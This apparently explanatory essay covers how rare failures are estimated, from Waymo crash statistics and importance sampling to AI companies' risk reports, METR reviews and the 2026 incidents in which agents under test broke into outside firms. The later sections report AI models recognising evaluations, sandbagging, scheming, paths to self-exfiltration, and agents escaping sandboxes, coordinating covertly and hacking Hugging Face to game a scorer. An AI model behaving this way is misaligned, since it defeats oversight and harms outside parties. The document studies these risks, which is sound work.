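| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
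|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row means that Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers,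 though that sample was small. The exact percentages depend partly on the researchers' judgment of which minor bumps a person would have reported.

In September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal". That description is fair for injuries on the streets where its cars drive, but the data do not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had one death over that distance, the upper limit on their death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Waymo does not report deaths separately, saying it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison.

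When deaths are this rare, the result can depend on how researchers count one or two crashes. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The company's comparison ignores fault, so by its method a crash like this would count against its cars. (The published figures do not include Dallas.)

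The comparison is also limited to surface streets in cities with little snow, and its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. It does not cover other companies, whose crash rates IIHS could not calculate because they do not publish their mileage.

A low crash rate can also hide a specific flaw. In June 2026, nearly 4,000 robotaxis were recalled after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Such a mistake may rarely cause an injury, so it would hardly affect the figures in the table, but at worst, a car could drive into a road crew.

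### Making danger more common

Simulated miles cost much less than real ones, but simulation has the same sampling problem as road testing. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) shows that as crashes become rarer, the number of simulated trips needed to estimate their probability with a given relative accuracy grows without limit.

Importance sampling gets around this by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the exaggeration. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the correction as a weight on each result. If p(x) is the real probability of situation x and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

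estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ c(x) × p(x)/q(x), summed over all n simulated trips

where c(x) is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if it does not.

Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply on 1 trip in 10,000, the driverless car crashes on 2% of those trips, and it never crashes otherwise. The crash rate is then 2 per million trips. In 10,000 ordinary simulated trips, testers would expect one sharp cut-in and would almost certainly see no crash.

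If testers put a sharp cut-in into half of the 10,000 trips, they would see about 100 crashes. Cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in the test as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is therefore 100/5,000 divided by 10,000 trips, or 2 per million trips. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce as many crashes.

The method works only if the testers know which situations to exaggerate. Suppose the car also crashes on 5 in a million of the trips without a cut-in, because low sun blinds its cameras. The testers simulated only 5,000 such trips, so they would probably see none of these crashes. Without foreseeing this failure, they would report a rate of about 2 in a million instead of the true 7, and the estimate would not look uncertain.

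Importance sampling also becomes inefficient when a situation has many variables, as a busy road does. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by changing very little of the traffic on a simulated highway built from records of real driving in Michigan. Most vehicles drove normally most of the time, but at critical moments the program made one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. This is reasonable because most fatal crashes involve only one or two vehicles.

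Feng and colleagues found that their method matched the accuracy of ordinary simulation with "multiple orders of magnitude" fewer test miles, meaning at least a hundredfold fewer. But they used records only from dry highways in daylight, so the crash rate they measured is for those conditions, however many miles they simulated.

### Searching for the likeliest crash

Importance sampling estimates how often a system fails. In adaptive stress testing, a program searches for the most probable way the system could fail. Probability matters because a tester can nearly always make a car crash in simulation, for instance by having an oncoming lorry swerve at the last moment. A crash that requires three independent events, each with a chance of 1 in 10, has a probability of 1 in 1,000. It deserves more attention than a crash that requires a single event with a chance of 1 in 100,000.

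*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The search program controlled the random events in a simulator, such as how each pilot flew before receiving a warning. It received a large reward if the aircraft nearly collided. Otherwise, it lost more points the farther apart they had stayed, so its score improved as it got closer to causing a failure. It also lost points for improbable events. The program tried many sequences and gradually concentrated on the kinds that scored well.

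Lee and colleagues ran the search on 100 encounters between two aircraft. In 18 of them, it found a way for the aircraft to come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the few seconds before a pilot responded to the first warning. A pilot told to climb because he was above the other aircraft might be below it by the time he responded, and would then climb towards it. The researchers reported their results to the system's developers.

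The figure of 18 in 100 is not a collision rate, because Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the program then searched for ways to make each encounter more dangerous. In much larger sets of ordinary simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the chance of a near-collision by 17% to 54% compared with the older system. The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe, since the search may have missed a failure.

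The simulator also limited what the program could find. Its simulated pilots obeyed every warning perfectly, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots' responses to MCAS. A search of this kind could include slow or confused pilots, but only if someone thought to let the program vary the pilots' behaviour.

Lee and colleagues also describe a version that looks for cases where a new system fails and an older one does not. This could be very useful after a software update, which may improve average performance but make some situations more dangerous.

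### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

An AI developer might test a chatbot on 1,000 questions before releasing it to people who will ask billions. If the chatbot fails on none of them, the rule of three says that result is still compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, or 3 million failures in a billion questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from a sample this small.

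Jones and colleagues' method relies on the fact that a test question can be dangerous even if the model answers it safely. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a tester with access to those probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply without waiting for it to appear. They call this chance the question's "elicitation probability". Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest values, and the highest values tend to rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows.

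An invented example shows the pattern.

| Number of questions | Highest chance of a harmful reply to any one question |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

The number of zeros halves each time the number of questions increases tenfold. A developer who asked 1,000 questions would almost certainly see no harmful reply. But the developer could forecast from the first two rows that, among 100,000 questions, one would get a harmful reply about a tenth of the times it was asked.

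Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities, p, in the test and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to the number of questions expected after release. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood, gives reasons to expect a straight line.

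Researchers tested the method by having an AI model write questions designed to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models tested in that experiment, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The lower rate is encouraging because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

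Some of the errors were very large, however. The average error across those settings, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. Most of the experiments also measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous advice in many different words. A smaller experiment counted any reply containing a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one question would get such a reply more than half the time.

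Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down when given different instructions about its job. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might behave differently when it could take real actions.

The largest simulated release was at most a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 questions to a billion extends the line to a million times the size of the test, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

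Researchers have since published many related methods. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists seven other papers from 2026 that apply the statistics of rare events to language models. A developer may also want examples of a rare behaviour to help fix it, and *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways to produce them. The simplest is to sample replies until some examples appear, then train a copy of the model to write more like them. No earlier training method did better. This is disappointing for the rarest behaviours, because finding the first few examples by brute force takes the most computation.

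### When the numbers stop applying

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the test. Suppose the robot hits someone on 1 in 100 trips over a wet floor and never on a dry one. If 1% of test trips are on wet floors, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, and the robot has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trips without a collision. If it does, the engineer would put the upper limit on the collision rate at 1 in 1,000. In winter, when 20% of trips are on wet floors, the rate rises to 1 in 500, which is twice that limit. Jones and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their forecasts, which do not account for users who ask new kinds of questions or attackers who adapt to the model.

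The trials must also be independent. If 1,000 taxis each complete a trip on a day when all the traffic lights work, the developer has 1,000 trials of ordinary driving but only one trial of whether the city's power stays on. Waymo's failure during the San Francisco blackout had this kind of shared cause, and more miles on normal days would not have revealed it.

Software updates raise a different problem because, strictly speaking, each new version has no record. A developer who restarted the count after every change would never reach 275 million miles. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of its service so far, but using the total to judge the latest version means assuming that it is at least roughly as safe as the earlier ones. The company says it tests each new version separately before release.

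Updates meant to fix a flaw may also fail. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because they could pass school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator began to investigate whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the company said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. A later change may have solved the problem, but schools are closed for much of the summer, so the number of stopped school buses the cars have encountered without a violation matters more than the number of months without a citation.

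Tests can also mislead when a system detects them and behaves differently while they last. In 2015, regulators discovered that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, because tests often have unrealistic details.

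In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use. The models distinguished the two at rates well above chance. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people.

Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 not to deceive its users or secretly break rules. The rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert behaviour less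 common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

The rule of three shows how much this can weaken a result. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, but recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In practice, the tester does not know how many tests the model recognised, because the model may not mention this in its reasoning.

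More realistic tests should help, but they do not remove the need for large samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes Deployment Simulation, a 2026 method that measures unwanted behaviour in conversations that resemble real use. The method's developers acknowledge that it cannot directly measure the rate of sufficiently rare behaviours.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

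Nobody can confirm a risk of 1 in a billion by testing, since that would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. Such figures come from calculations, and a calculation can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability if the expert's argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. If A means that the analysis is sound, the full probability of a disaster is

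P(disaster) = P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, to the total risk. The possibility that the analysis is right contributes only about 1 in a billion. The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

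Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider as their test case because some people feared that the particle accelerator might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That number could describe the whole risk only if an analyst were almost inconceivably sure of the underlying physics.

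The collider may still have been safe, because a flawed proof of safety can have a true conclusion, and P(disaster | not A) may itself be tiny. If the risk in the example were 1 in a billion even when the analysis was flawed, the total risk would still be 1 in a billion. The argument is weak in practice because nobody knows P(disaster | not A), and an analyst can make the total look alarming or negligible by choosing a different value for it.

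AECL's tiny probabilities of failure for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out the software errors that caused its overdoses. A designer should ask what the analysts left out before using a similar figure in any decision rule.

Making the original calculation more precise would barely help. In the example, cutting the calculated risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would leave the total at about 1 in 100,000. A second analysis that reached the same conclusion by a different route would help much more. If each analysis had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk were 1 in 100 only if both were flawed, the total would fall to about 1 in 90 million. But analysts often share textbooks, data and assumptions, and a second analysis helps much less if it can fail for the same reason as the first, as with the taxi's second bumper sensor.

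## How do AI developers and regulators analyse catastrophic scenarios?

The leading AI companies argue from scenarios, because testing cannot confirm that the risk of catastrophe is tiny and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. They name a severe harm, describe the ways a model could bring it about, and set a capability threshold, the level of skill at which the harm becomes realistic. Then they test the model, decide on safeguards and publish a report on the remaining risk.

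OpenAI has a fairly specific threshold for rating a model's biological capability as "High". A model meets it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without the model (Wallace, Watkins et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

### One report, step by step

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) follows most of this sequence. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily, often as an autonomous agent, but only selected customers had access to it.

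Anthropic describes an indirect harm, in which a model that writes much of a powerful organisation's code could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later disaster more likely. The company gives priority to very large effects, such as raising the chance of a global catastrophe by half (from 2% to 3%, for example). Its analysis excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

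Next come six paths to the harm:

- The model quietly does poor work across safety research in general.
- It sabotages particular safety research.
- It hides flaws in code that a future, hostile model could exploit.
- It corrupts the training data of future models.
- It copies itself out of the company's computers and operates on its own.
- It sets up an unauthorised copy of itself that keeps running inside the company.

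Anthropic does not claim that the list is complete, only that it is "sufficiently representative" of the risks it wants to cover.

A simple capability threshold was little help here because Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might manage every task on the six paths if nobody monitored it and it could fail and try again. So the company asked whether the model could do the tasks secretly and without practice.

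SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without giving itself away. In runs with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models had almost never succeeded. At that rate, a model that made 20 independent attempts would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, unless a failed attempt alerted somebody first. In another test, an AI interrogator tried to extract a password over a long conversation, and no recent Claude model could reliably keep it secret.

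Anthropic acknowledges that none of these tests reproduces the tasks on the six paths. The testers also wrote the secret into the model's instructions, and a model may be more likely to accidentally reveal something it has just read than a goal it acquired in training.

The company then combines two judgements. The model must attempt something harmful, and the attempt must get past the safeguards, so

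P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Evidence about the first factor comes mainly from studying the model's training and behaviour. The second depends on safeguards such as isolating the model from other systems, using AI to review code changes, and searching records of the model's work for signs of trouble. Anthropic gives its overall verdict in words, so these numbers are invented. If each factor is 1%, the risk is 1 in 10,000. But the estimates of both factors rely on tests of how well the model can hide things, so an error in those tests could affect both. This would be a common-cause failure, like mud on both of the taxi's bumper sensors. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that the model hides things far better than the tests suggest, in which case each factor is 50%. The total risk rises to about 1 in 740.

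Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed that in about 8% of training episodes, a technical error gave the scoring software access to the model's written reasoning. A model scored on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make it less useful to researchers trying to find out what the model is doing.

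Anthropic also admits that it did not know how risky the model was when staff first received it. The most worrying early behaviour appeared in their everyday work, not in the test suite. Training had shown loosely similar behaviour, so this was partly foreseen, but nobody knew how it would carry over to real use. The company responded by adding exercises that penalised the model for behaviour such as gaining access it had not been given. It judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk for this model but that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

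### What outside reviewers disputed

Four months later, Anthropic raised its rating of this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report in October. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

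METR had already reached a similarly split verdict in May, when it reviewed a February report from Anthropic (METR, 2026). The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

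METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the absence of alarming reports since the release supported it. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the February evidence. That seems a fair judgement of Opus 4.6, but a company cannot use evidence that arrives after a release to decide whether to release the model.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model and disagreed mainly about how much models' ability to notice when they are being tested might weaken the evidence that they were well behaved.

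Another dispute concerned Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI speeding up its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2, but wrote in the private version of the same report that it plausibly had. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

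A threshold of 2 is hard to apply when the measurement is so imprecise. METR's later estimates of how much faster Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on METR's assumptions about how difficult the tasks were. A company could decide in advance to act once the top of the range reaches the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

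Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, and publishing the details could add to the danger METR was investigating, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

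Reviewers can also begin with their own question instead of a company's argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* piloted this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk that AI agents inside those companies could start running without permission.

### Testing the most a model could do

Evaluators sometimes assume the worst about how people will use a model and measure the most it could do. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. The usual safety test, counting how often a model refuses dangerous requests, shows little about such a model because an attacker can train it to stop refusing. OpenAI also could not withdraw the model once people had copies.

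Wallace and colleagues had to decide how capable an attacker to plan for, much as a nuclear regulator chooses the largest pipe break that a plant must survive. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and found that this need not make it less capable. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and at hacking-competition puzzles.

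The retrained model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below "High" in both subjects. It answered written questions about biology well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It might be slightly more capable in biology than other models that people could already download. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

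A test like this gives the worst case only for the methods tried. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best training techniques but looked at some alternatives only briefly, and attackers can apply techniques invented later to a model that is already public. The researchers also did not retrain the rival models, whose worst cases were probably worse than their scores suggest, and this makes the comparison more cautious.

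Comparing each release with what is already available can miss a large cumulative increase in capability, even if the tests are perfect. If each of ten releases is 5% more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the tenth is 63% more capable than the model that preceded the first.

Worst-case testing is harder when the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI's testers could reward their model for doing its best, but a model with aims of its own might deliberately do badly, which researchers call "sandbagging". Anthropic tried to draw out Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets by improving the prompts and by testing a version trained to comply with harmful requests. Neither raised the model's success rate much. But Anthropic did not train the model on the secrecy tests, partly because the obvious way to do so would make it unrealistically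 good at them. The company could not rule out sandbagging.

### Borrowing from older industries

Other industries had been assessing catastrophic risks for decades before AI companies began. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, an early proposal to borrow those industries' methods, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques used in fields such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. They admitted that these techniques would be obvious to any professional risk manager.

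One of the techniques they recommended most strongly was the Delphi technique, in which experts make forecasts separately, often anonymously, and somebody collates them. They also recommended bow tie diagrams, which show a disaster in the middle, its causes and preventive measures on one side, and its consequences and the measures to limit them on the other. They were a little less enthusiastic about System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They thought fault trees might be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe could involve politics and economics as well as broken parts.

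AI companies have also started to borrow the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has much the same form. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, and lists the argument's limitations. One claim is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is that the company has considered enough scenarios.

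Stating that last claim openly is useful because every safety case depends on it, but the claim is very hard to support. A developer can gather evidence about a model's secrecy by testing the model, but no test will produce the scenarios that nobody considered. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises the company for disclosing so much but criticises it for leaving cyberattacks out of its core threat models. The omission was awkward because AI agents broke into real systems during tests that summer. Safeguards on the list can also fail unnoticed. The August report disclosed an 11-month gap in a filter meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse.

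A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that this assumption undermined their search for hazards. An AI company that expects to find low risk could make the same mistake, and METR's criticism of the February survey suggests this is a real concern.

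### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Unlike most AI developers, nuclear engineers estimate the probability of an accident. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they break an accident into steps, estimate how likely each step is, and combine the estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, proposes a version for AI. Assessors trace how a system's features could lead to societal harm, place each risk in a band of likelihood and severity, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each rating.

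The research group SaferAI produced more detailed models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It divided cyberattacks into steps and asked experts how AI with a given level of skill would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. It then ran many simulations, drawing each figure from a range, to estimate the range of possible losses.

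Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 200 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $5 million of damage with each success. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 300 and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $45 million. But if each of the three figures could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

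People disagree about whether such numbers mean anything without a record of accidents. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks the study of how people might lose control of AI is too new for confident limits on the risk, even over a few months. Nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and AI research might suddenly accelerate. She also thinks companies' present claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to spend less time checking safety cases and more time producing and publishing new evidence.

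Her complaint about vagueness is also an argument for using numbers. Anthropic's "very low" is an estimate too, and readers may take it to mean anything from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million. An analyst who writes down a probability for each step at least gives critics something definite to dispute. But people may quote the final figure and forget how weak its basis was, as happened with the NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

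The nuclear industry had this argument in the 1970s, when it too had little experience of severe accidents. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review panel concluded in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The study's comparison of scenarios was useful even though its estimate of the total risk was doubtful. It had warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island, two months after the NRC's withdrawal, involved both.

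AI risk models are likely to be useful in the same way. Their estimates deserve more trust for cybercrime, where companies have years of records, than for an AI system seizing control, where every step is a guess. Waiting for an accident record would not show how large the risk of a catastrophe is either, because a decade without one would be likely even if the risk were 1 in 100 a year.

A better check is to forecast smaller events. Since 1979 the NRC has studied incidents at nuclear plants to estimate how close each came to damaging a reactor core. An AI company could similarly predict how many unauthorised actions its monitors will catch in the next three months, then publish both the prediction and the result. If its predictions of common events are badly wrong, nobody should rely on its estimates of rare ones.

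### What the law requires

Companies can change the rules they set for themselves. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI policy, objects in a list reprinted by Mowshowitz that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Laws now require some of the steps, but they mostly let developers choose the method.

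The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers scenarios in the most detail. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write scenarios for each such risk, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity in numbers or words. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them was scheduled to begin a year later.

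California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, they must explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how they manage the risk from models they use only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a kind the law specifies. It does not prescribe a method for finding scenarios or set an acceptable level of risk. After an accident, people may also dispute whether the risk was "foreseeable", because accidents seem easier to foresee in hindsight.

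New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California gives developers 15 days to report such incidents.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors should be able to tell whether a company followed its own framework, but judging whether the framework covers the right scenarios will be much harder.

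## Why were the 2026 AI agent incidents not foreseen?

In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into the computer systems of real outside organisations during a security test. Nobody noticed until August, and Anthropic disclosed the incident in September. When the company published its report on six paths to catastrophe in April, the attack had already happened, and it did not match any of the six. The report was about much larger harms, but the incident would presumably have been relevant to its readers.

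By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute had disclosed cases of this kind. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The three best-documented cases happened during tests of hacking skill. In a typical test, called "capture the flag", an agent has to break into a mock computer system and retrieve a secret text. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop the public from using a model for hacking, so that they can measure the most it can do. They then depend on the test environment, or on the agent's restraint, to protect everyone else.

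### OpenAI and Hugging Face: seven weeks of warnings

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents took credentials and copied some private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though agents running its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

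OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and to reach the internet through it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

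The agents were trying to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the secret text without doing the exercise, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

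OpenAI's technical report traces the message board to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file. Staff and monitoring software detected signs of trouble several times before the company understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
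| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the shared service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
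| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the break-in the next day |

The July repair would have been sensible against an ordinary intruder. OpenAI removed the stolen access, closed the flaw the agents had used and told the software's maker about it. But OpenAI then restarted agents of the same kind on the same tasks, many of which they could not solve honestly. By 8 July these agents had built a new message board and found another way to the internet.

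OpenAI wrongly assumed that fixing the flaw would contain the agents. At first, the failure was probably unlisted, since OpenAI had designed the test environment for agents that worked separately. One investigator later published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so even specialists had not expected everything that happened. After 27 June, though, it was an ignored failure, because responders had identified the test responsible and could have stopped it.

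A disaster is foreseeable if a specific warning reached someone able to act, and the June alert comes close to that standard. It did not include a warning that the agents would attack another company. But agents in unrelated training work had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, and a review of what OpenAI's agents were doing online might have uncovered this. OpenAI found no evidence that the May activity led to the July attack.

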